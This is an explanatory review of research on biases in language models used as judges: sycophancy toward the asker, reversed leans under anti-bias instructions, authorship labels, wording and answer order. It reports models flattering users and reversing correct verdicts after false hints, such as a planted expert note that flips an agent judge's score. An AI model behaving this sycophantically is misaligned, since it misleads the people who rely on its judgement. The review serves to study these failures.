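Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 60 personal disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or an inheritance. Each dispute had one set of facts and two accounts, one from each party. Every prompt included both accounts in full, so the model didn't have to guess what the other side would say. Prompts about the same dispute differed only in the order of the accounts and in which one was labelled "my side" and which "their side". The model had to say which side it would take, answering only "You" or "Them".

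Two orders and two ways of assigning the labels gave 240 prompts. The researchers averaged over the orders, so a preference for whichever account came first could not produce the result. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Instead of counting answers, they measured how strongly a model leaned towards one party, using the probabilities it gave to the two possible words:

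*lean towards party A = ln(probability of siding with A ÷ probability of siding with B)*

The lean is measured in logits. A lean of 0 means the model is evenly divided, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Changing the label on party A's account from "their side" to "my side" raised the lean towards A by an average of 9.3 logits in GPT-4.1 and 16.1 in Qwen. Qwen favoured the asker in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 usually did too, but it sometimes leaned against the asker.

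A shift of 9.3 logits matters most in close disputes, where people have most reason to want a judge. Suppose GPT-4.1 would be evenly divided without the labels, and the labels shift it equally in both directions. Party A would then win 99 per cent of the time when labelled the asker and 1 per cent when labelled the opponent, an asker effect of 98 points. But if the model would favour A by 10 logits without the labels, A would win more than 99 per cent of the time under either label, and the asker effect would be less than half a point.

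#### Telling the model to be impartial

Christian and Mazor tried telling the model not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was asking, or to answer as it would if it didn't know. Qwen's lean towards the asker stayed above 11 logits with all three instructions. GPT-4.1's lean fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits with two of them, but when the prompt told it not to be "biased in my favor just because I'm the one asking", it favoured the opponent by 5.9 logits. In an otherwise even dispute, and with the same assumption as before, party A would then win 5 per cent of the time as the asker and 95 per cent as the opponent. A critic who adds "don't just agree with me" to a prompt might therefore have a fair summary rejected.

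Showing the model a verdict from a blinded copy of itself reduced its lean towards the asker most. The researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and gave this version to a fresh copy of the same model. They then showed the copy's verdict to the original model before it gave its own. The original still leaned towards the asker, but much less than with the same instructions alone. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy's verdict favoured the asker, and 76 per cent when it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent.

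Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they overruled an unbiased answer they had been given. The evidence doesn't quite show that the sycophancy was knowing, since the labels were still in the prompt and may have kept influencing the answer as they had before. A person can skip this last step and use the blinded copy's verdict directly. That verdict can't depend on who is asking unless something else in the texts reveals it.

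Blinding works only if the model never sees the labels. In a companion experiment, Christian and Mazor asked models for decisions on matters such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. Including those details changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.9 logits. When the researchers told it to answer as if it didn't know them, the difference grew to 9.2 logits. Giving it a redacted description in the same conversation and telling it to consider only that removed the measurable preference for particular groups, but its answers were still 7.3 logits away from those it gave when it had never seen the details. A critic who has already typed "my summary" would therefore do better to start a new conversation than to ask the model to ignore the label.

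Both models are now old, and they answered in one word without reasoning first. Asking whether a model would "side with me" also encourages the model to be loyal in a way that "does this summary match this statement?" does not. A model judging a summary can also check it against the source text. For these reasons, the asker effect on a current model's fairness verdicts could be much smaller. The effect is easy to measure by swapping the labels, keeping every other word the same and comparing the answers.

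### When the model hears only one side

Many people who ask about a dispute supply only their own account. The best-known evidence on how models respond is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

That figure is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, as the detailed results in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues show. On general requests for advice, human replies that took a clear position endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged 87 per cent, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

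The 49 seems to be an average of this gap and the results from two other collections. The first is 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The second is a set of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 per cent of these, again counting only replies that took a clear position.

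Unclear replies made up between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's output on the advice questions, so leaving them out matters. When the researchers counted every reply, nine of the 11 models still explicitly endorsed users more often than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The 51 per cent figure for the Reddit posts could reflect either a bias towards the asker or poor judgment, since a coin toss would have cleared half of the posters. A better test presents the same conflict from both sides, as does ELEPHANT, a related benchmark that Cheng also helped to develop. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), ELEPHANT takes 1,591 posts whose writers the community had cleared and retells each one from the other party's point of view. The model sees one version at a time and judges whether the narrator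 is at fault.

*When the market asks no price* reports that models told both parties they were not at fault in 48 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Some of these verdicts may be correct, since people can fall out without anyone behaving badly. But someone must have been at fault in many of these conflicts, and in those cases the model gave each person the answer they hoped for.

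The two versions differ in their wording as well as their narrator, so this is not quite the asker effect. A model that accepts whatever it reads would also clear both parties, even if it had no tendency to please the asker. Either cause creates the same problem for someone checking a summary. If the critic describes the expert's view from memory and asks whether the description is fair, the model has only the critic's account of what the expert said. The expert could ask the same model whether the critic had distorted her view, without quoting the summary, and also get a yes.

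### Summaries written for one side

A model that knows which side the asker is on can also slant the summaries it writes. A critic might never notice this if, for instance, they ask a model to condense the expert's statement and then check their own summary against the condensed version.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, studied such tilts in summaries of 200 rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They had two models, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise each ruling several times. One prompt gave no role, while others told the model that it was a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one of the parties. Other models then listed the facts in each ruling, marked which ones helped a given party, and checked which ones appeared in the summaries. The researchers calculated the tilt as a difference:

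*tilt = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included*

In criminal cases, summaries for the defence had a tilt of only 0.01 or 0.04 towards the defendant, depending on which model did the checking. Neutral summaries, written without any role, tilted more towards the defendant, at 0.05. The attorneys' summaries included fewer facts overall, even though o1 made them almost twice as long as its neutral ones.

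People saw a much clearer difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but said the same of fewer than 20 per cent of its prosecution summaries. Their agreement was moderate on criminal cases (a kappa of 0.47) and weaker on private disputes (0.28).

The models were partly following instructions. The attorney prompts asked for arguments that supported the client and for answers to likely counterarguments, so the results don't show that just mentioning one's role would have the same effect. They suggest that counting facts can miss a slant that readers notice at once, probably because the slant lies in which arguments a summary develops and which it argues against. A judge that only calculates coverage could miss it too.

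### Does a verdict survive an objection?

A critic who dislikes a verdict can argue with it. If a model flags S2 as exaggerated, the critic may reply, "But that's obviously what she means." The model should sometimes change its verdict, for instance when the critic points to a sentence it overlooked, but not merely because the critic insists.

SycEval, one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, tests this with questions that have definite answers. In their version, a model first answers questions from a set of 500 in mathematics and 500 in medicine. Another model then writes objections to each answer. The weakest objection only asserts a different answer, while stronger ones appeal to authority, give reasons or cite sources, all of them invented if the first answer was correct. The benchmark counts separately how often a model gives up a correct answer and how often it gives up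 a wrong one, since a single rate of changed answers would reward a model for keeping its wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues tested three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The finished versions switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 43 per cent of cases for SmolLM3, 68 per cent for OLMo 3 and 46 per cent for Tülu 3. Larger models may resist pressure better, but a persistent user has more room to shift the standard for "fair" than to dispute a calculation, which a model can recheck.

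The same design would work for summaries. A researcher could take a verdict known to be right and have the asker object to it, once without new evidence and once with a genuine, relevant quotation from the source. A good judge would ignore the first objection and reconsider after the second. A model that yields to both gives the more stubborn party an advantage, which adds to any effect that who is asking had on its first answer.

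### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which developers train a model to give the replies that people prefer. People often like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had released intermediate versions.

Developers build such a model in several stages:

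1. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good replies.
3. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better.
4. Some developers add further training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Yang and colleagues used three tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model gives in when a user objects. In an older test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about half the time. The ELEPHANT score used here measures how often replies to requests for advice comfort users, avoid direct guidance or accept their assumptions. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

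| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
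| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy on opinions and advice was already there after fine-tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, when the developers trained the model on checkable tasks. Surrender to objections, by contrast, was highest right after pre-training, although models at that stage often produce malformed answers that are hard to score.

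The researchers also identified a pattern in the models' activations that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly the training data evoked it. On average, fine-tuning data and preference data evoked it about equally in SmolLM3. Of the other two models, fine-tuning data evoked it more strongly in one and preference data in the other. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four datasets that evoked the pattern most strongly in each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

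Human preferences could still be part of the cause. In all three models, the replies marked as better evoked the pattern more than the rejected ones did. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so a tendency to agree could have come from that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could not examine how commercial developers train their own models. But their results suggest that choosing a model that skipped preference training isn't enough to get a neutral judge.

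The test of opinions is closest to the critic's situation. It covers politics, philosophy and research on language models, and the finished models agreed with the user 92 to 94 per cent of the time. A critic who begins a request with "I'm opposed to mandatory testing" gives the model the same kind of information that influenced these answers.

### Does tilted advice mislead the asker?

A biased answer does less harm if the recipient can see the bias. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove.

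People who got approval felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 25 per cent in the live conversations and by 43 and 62 per cent in the imagined ones. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 10 to 28 per cent. The approving model was much less likely to mention how the other person might see things. Yet participants in the live conversations rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Telling participants in one of the imagined conflicts that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not weaken its effect on them.

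People also failed to notice the slant. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that 7 per cent of participants who received approval spontaneously described the AI as unbiased or objective, compared with 8 per cent of those who received disapproval, a difference that was not statistically significant. A critic whose summary is judged fair can hardly tell from the tone of the answer whether the model would have reached the same verdict had the summary been presented as someone else's.

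These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how people would have felt without any advice. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving model talking people out of their position. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) added a comparison with no advice and got a more reassuring result.

The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either talked to an ordinary AI model or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

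The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the advice would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than no advice did.

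Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice still carried useful information. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary model made people more accurate, and choices converged more when the model mentioned more facts and opposing arguments. People may also expect flattery and discount it. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, which fits this explanation, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

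The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they also seem to conflict on what people want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an approving model to a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found a model with extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable than one with the ordinary amount. People may like about as much agreement as current models offer.

To see whether sycophancy was getting worse, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but it gives no reason to assume the newest models have overcome the problem.

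Advice about an investment also differs from a verdict on a summary. A conversation full of arguments gives people something to weigh, even if most of the arguments point one way. A bare "yes, that's fair" gives them much less. Suppose a judge passes 95 per cent of fair summaries and 75 per cent of unfair ones when they belong to the asker, and that half of all the summaries people submit are fair. The chance that a summary is fair after it passes is

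*0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.75) = 0.56*

which is barely better than the 0.50 the asker started with. If the judge rejects the summary, the chance that it is unfair is

*0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83*

An asker who knows that the judge is lenient should therefore take its objections seriously and give its approval little weight. But this works only if the judge leans towards the asker. A single sentence asking GPT-4.1 not to be biased reversed its lean, and an asker who kept discounting its approval would then be correcting in the wrong direction.

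## Do labels, wording or order change the verdict?

Hiding which side the asker is on removes one irrelevant influence on a model's verdict, but a prompt usually contains others. It may name a text's author or hint at the answer. The question can be worded positively or negatively, and if there are two texts, one has to come first. None of this affects whether the critic has described the AI expert fairly, so a reliable judge would ignore it.

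### Naming the author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models rate the same text differently when the prompt names a different author. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

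When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most for Deepseek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.2 points over all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 was not statistically significant.

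Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning included the assumption that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model may therefore have been rating how well the statement fitted its supposed author as well as the statement itself. The label didn't always lower agreement, and on the war in Gaza it raised Deepseek Reasoner's by 1.2 points.

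Expectations of this kind could easily distort a verdict on a summary. If the prompt introduces the expert as "an anti-AI campaigner", a judge that relies on what such campaigners usually believe might accept S2, the exaggerated summary, and judge S1, the fair one, too mild. But the models Germani and Spitale tested, all now old, rated their agreement with a claim and had no source to check it against. A judge that reads the expert's own words has less need to guess her views.

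Another common label identifies a summary as the judge's own or another model's. People often ask a chatbot whether its own summary, or one from another chatbot, is fair. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured the effect of such labels on ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because they had all chosen from the same sentences, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

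The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. They then presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A gap of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is modest, but it could decide which of two similar drafts scores higher.

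In Germani and Spitale's experiment, the same kind of label had the opposite effect on three of the four models, which agreed less with a statement when told they had written it than when the prompt named no author. Models may be less likely to endorse a political opinion as their own than a choice of story ingredients, but neither experiment tested that explanation. It is therefore hard to predict whether an authorship label would make a verdict on fairness more or less favorable. Leaving the label out and asking in a new conversation avoids the problem.

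### Hints about the answer

A false note about an agent's work can change a judge's verdict even when the judge checks the facts for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that assess whether an AI agent has completed a task, and that can run code, query databases and open files. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. The researchers then added a false note to the prompt saying that an expert had already screened the work and found that it failed. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows, but it scored the work 0.70 and failed the agent.

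That is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem. For the main experiment, the researchers used four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) and five collections of tasks whose results a program can verify. Each judge assessed a task three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. It then assessed the task three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. They counted how often the note turned a right answer into a wrong one:

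*harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that the note made wrong ÷ all verdicts that were correct without it*

The rate was above zero for every judge on every collection and reached 40 per cent. Even after a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

In 67 per cent of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75 per cent of Opus's, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. The two Claude models were slightly more likely to flip when they investigated for longer, while the other two models were less likely to. Difficult tasks may both take longer and leave more doubt, so this doesn't show that longer investigation made the Claude models worse.

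Nobody had told the judges that the note was false, and a human who had checked the database might also wonder what the expert had noticed. But a judge that drops a correct finding whenever someone claims to have looked first adds little to that person's opinion.

In a further test of hints, Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a piece of failed work contained. A hint that asserted an error changed its answers much more than one that asked it to check for an error. Confident hints had more effect than tentative ones, and hints attributed to a domain expert had more effect than those attributed to another model. This evidence suggests that asking a model to "check whether I have exaggerated her view" is much safer than telling it "I've been told that this exaggerates her view".

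Notes alleging failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success on four of the five collections. If the same is true of summaries, it would be easier to get a judge to reject a fair summary than to accept an unfair one. The expert could unintentionally bias the judge against a fair summary by mentioning that her colleagues all consider it a straw man. Nobody seems to have tested this on summaries, where the evidence is less clear-cut than a count of rows.

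The wording of a question can hint at an answer, as in "Doesn't this exaggerate her view?" *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on questions that name either the correct answer or a wrong one. Each question comes in many phrasings, some of them negated. The paper reports that a model can have high average accuracy but almost no robustness across these combined changes. For example, a model that got one wording in ten wrong for every question would be 90 per cent accurate, but it would not answer any question correctly in all ten wordings.

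### "Is this fair?" or "Is this a straw man?"

Even without a hint, the critic has to choose how to word the question. A good summary should get a yes to "Is this fair?" but a no to "Is this a straw man?" No published experiment seems to compare these two questions on the same summaries.

"Fair" and "straw man" are also not exact opposites. S3 is unfair because it leaves something out and S5 because it improves the expert's argument, but neither is a straw man. A judge can therefore answer no to both questions about S3 or S5 without contradicting itself, though answering yes to both is always a contradiction. "Is this fair?" and "Is this unfair?" make a better test, because a consistent judge must give them opposite answers.

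Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study positive and negative wording of this kind in model judges in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. The most detailed measurements are in Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which uses moral dilemmas instead of summaries. Huang asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, collecting 1.35 million answers.

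The method carries over to summaries easily. Let *p₁* be how often a judge answers yes to "Is this fair?" and *p₂* how often it answers no to "Is this unfair?" Both answers favour the summary, so

*lean towards "fair" = p₁ + p₂ − 1*

*pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂*

Suppose *p₁* is 0.5 and *p₂* is 0.9. The judge leans towards "fair" by 0.4, but its pull of −0.4 means it is also biased towards answering no. It would seem undecided if we asked only the first question and nearly certain if we asked only the second.

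Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a pull of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". It almost always answered no, whether asked if it approved or if it opposed. When Huang listed "no" first, the pull weakened to about −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word itself, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its place in the list.

A judge can also tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, whichever word stands for agreement. To measure this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied both their meaning and their order. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had seemed almost unbiased in the yes-or-no version, with a pull of −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A judge like this, asked to pick A or B, would tend to find a summary fair when asked if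 it is fair and unfair when asked if it is unfair. The usual check, reversing the yes-or-no question, would not have revealed this bias.

Every model Huang tested had at least one such bias, and asking for reasoning changed the mix of biases but didn't eliminate them. The direction of a bias is hard to predict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with questions, and found that they preferred to answer no, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing the answer options from A and B to yes and no raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Huang's results show that newer models don't all share this preference.

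There are two reasons to expect smaller effects on summaries than on moral dilemmas. First, many claims in a summary can be checked line by line against the source, while a moral dilemma has no source text that settles the answer. Second, *JudgeSense*, a benchmark that rewords the instructions given to model judges, reports that verdicts on factual accuracy were highly stable, while verdicts on coherence varied more between judges. Rewording a question such as "Does her statement support this claim?" will therefore probably change the verdict less often than rewording a question about overall fairness.

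The other reason is that wording has little influence on clear cases. Huang describes the effect with a formula, which for summaries would be

*P("fair") = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))*

Here *θ* is how fair the judge finds the summary, from −1 to 1, *m* is how strongly the wording shifts the verdict, and *s* is how gradually the judge moves from one verdict to the other. The sign before *m* depends on which wording the asker chooses. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. A summary with a *θ* of 0.8 passes more than 99 per cent of the time under either wording. A borderline summary with a *θ* of 0 passes 88 per cent of the time under one wording and 12 per cent under the other.

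The form of the answer matters too. When Huang's models rated each course of action on a scale, their ratings varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across 24 equivalent versions of the question. Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words, and these decisions, as classified by another model, agreed closely with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). A critic would probably get a steadier answer by asking for a rating or a written assessment than for a yes or no.

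### Policies described as existing

The wording of the position can also affect a model's answer. In October 2026, news reports said that chatbots tend to favour whatever is already in place. The reports were based on *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers gave six chatbots 24 policy dilemmas. One asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration if this meant losing some of their emissions savings. The researchers set the loss in each dilemma at every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and presented each version both as a new plan and as an existing one, which produced 28,800 replies. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots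 hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots supported a plan 70 per cent of the time if it was already in place and 34 per cent if it was new.

The researchers also report that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages give a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger number presumably comes from a statistical model that compares matching versions of each dilemma. The researchers found no strong sign of the effect in advice on recipes and home heating.

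A preference for the word "no" could explain some of the effect. In one version of the turbine dilemma, a political staffer asks whether to introduce the pause, and in the other, whether to repeal it. The chatbot opposed both changes, so "no" would have answered both questions. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers needed another model to sort the replies, which suggests that the chatbots could answer in their own words.

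The same doubt applies to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which put proposals from Swiss referendums to several models. Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. The paper interprets this as aversion to change, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same result. The other models voted no about half the time. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in all four languages tested, while Mistral's and Llama's answers often changed with the language.

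Earlier work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that language models giving moral advice prefer inaction to action and have a bias between yes and no. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* explains that people also prefer inaction, though less strongly, but do not show the yes-or-no bias.

Recommending a policy is a different task from judging whether someone has described it fairly. The existing-policy effect matters here only if a judge's opinion of a proposal influences its verdict on the summary. If it does, the critic could affect the verdict by writing that the expert "wants to continue a custom of testing" instead of "wants to impose testing". S4, the weak man, makes testing sound like established practice. A judge that favours existing policies might overrate the case S4 gives her and miss that it leaves out her main reason.

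A judge should sometimes react to this difference, though. If the expert were defending a rule already in force and the critic presented it as a new demand, the critic would be misrepresenting her position.

### Which text comes first

Anyone who asks a model to compare two summaries must put one of them first. Researchers have known since 2023 that swapping the two texts can reverse a model's verdict. They measure the problem in two ways, both of which require the judge to see every pair in both orders:

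*position bias = |share of comparisons won by the first text − 0.5|*

*consistency = pairs with the same winner in both orders ÷ all pairs*

Position bias and consistency can give very different impressions of the same judge. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries in both orders, making 200 comparisons. In 20 pairs it picks whichever summary is shown first both times, in another 20 it picks whichever is shown second, and in the remaining 60 it picks the same summary in both orders. The summary shown first wins 40 comparisons in the first group, none in the second and 60 in the third, which is half of the 200, so the position bias is zero. But the consistency is only 60 per cent, because the order decided the winner in 40 of the pairs.

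If the judge had picked the first text in all 40 of those pairs, the first text would have won 140 of the 200 comparisons. The bias would then be 0.20 and the consistency still 60 per cent. In general, if *F* is the fraction of pairs in which the first text always wins and *S* the fraction in which the second always wins, and the judge never declares a tie,

*position bias = |F − S| ÷ 2*

*consistency = 1 − F − S*

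Consistency can be at most 1 minus twice the position bias, so a large bias guarantees poor consistency, but consistency can also be poor when the bias is small.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the position bias of 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found that it ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. The table lists six of these judges and the highest consistency each could reach, given its bias, if it always picked a winner.

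| Judge | Position bias | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 61.6% |

Newer and more expensive judges tended to have less bias, but there were many exceptions. The researchers had predicted a bias below 0.05 for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met it. GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 0.013, much lower than that of the larger GPT-5.4.

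Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had two of the worst position biases, yet both gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a comparison unchanged. A judge that gives the same answer three times may simply be picking the first summary each time.

The difference between bias and consistency also appears in real data. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small or mid-sized models compare texts that people had already rated. One set contained 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, and the other contained 200 student essays marked from 1 to 6. The table below shows the results for two of the models. "Close" and "far" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest differences in human ratings, and the last column shows how often the first text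 won when swapping the two texts reversed the verdict.

| Judge and texts | Consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Reversals favouring the first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, school texts | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, school texts | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 79% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% |

On the school texts, the two judges had nearly the same consistency. But GPT-5.4-nano's reversals went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, giving a position bias of about 0.02, while nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's favoured the first text, giving a bias of about 0.09. Position bias alone would therefore make GPT-5.4-nano look far more dependable. *Judging the Judges*, a study of 15 judges by Shi, Ma and colleagues, also measures consistency separately from whether a judge favours the first or second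 position.

A judge's preference for the first or second text can change with the task. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model almost always favoured the first text if it was judging school texts and the second if it was judging essays. Measuring a judge's position bias on one task therefore isn't enough to correct for it on another.

A comparison in just one order can't separate a judge's preference from the effect of position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this with a model based on log-odds, the scale that Christian and Mazor used for personal disputes. In a simplified form, if L₁ is the log-odds of picking S1 when it comes first and L₂ when it comes second,

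*preference for S1 = (L₁ + L₂) ÷ 2*

*pull of the first position = (L₁ − L₂) ÷ 2*

Suppose a judge picks S1 88 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so the preference and the pull are both 1. Without the pull, the judge would pick S1 about 73 per cent of the time. Testing only the first order would make the judge look much surer than that, while testing only the second would hide its preference. When the researchers applied the full model to comparisons of news summaries, they also found systematic order effects.

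### Why close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker found that reversals were more common when the texts were similar in quality. With school texts, GPT-5.4-mini reversed its verdict on 34 per cent of the pairs closest in quality and 4 per cent of those furthest apart. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 43 and 4 per cent. As with wording, a slight bias is most likely to change the verdict when the judge has almost no preference.

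Brocai and Becker find this reassuring because they want to rank many texts, and confusing two neighbours hardly affects a ranking. Occasional errors also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A judge's consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how closely its ranking matched the human one. The correlation for consistency over all pairs was 0.56, which was not statistically significant with only 12 results. They conclude that researchers shouldn't reject a judge just because it often reverses itself on close pairs.

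That makes sense for someone marking 200 essays, but a person in a dispute usually has only one pair of summaries to compare, and the two are likely to be close. People are more likely to argue over whether the critic should have written "she estimates the risk at one in ten" or "she guesses at a one in ten chance" than over whether S2 is worse than S1. The two versions share almost every word, and a judge with even a mild position bias might choose whichever came first.

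Choosing the wrong one of two nearly fair summaries does little harm to a critic who only wants an acceptable draft. It does more harm when the two sides have agreed to accept the verdict, because the small difference between the versions is what they disagree about.

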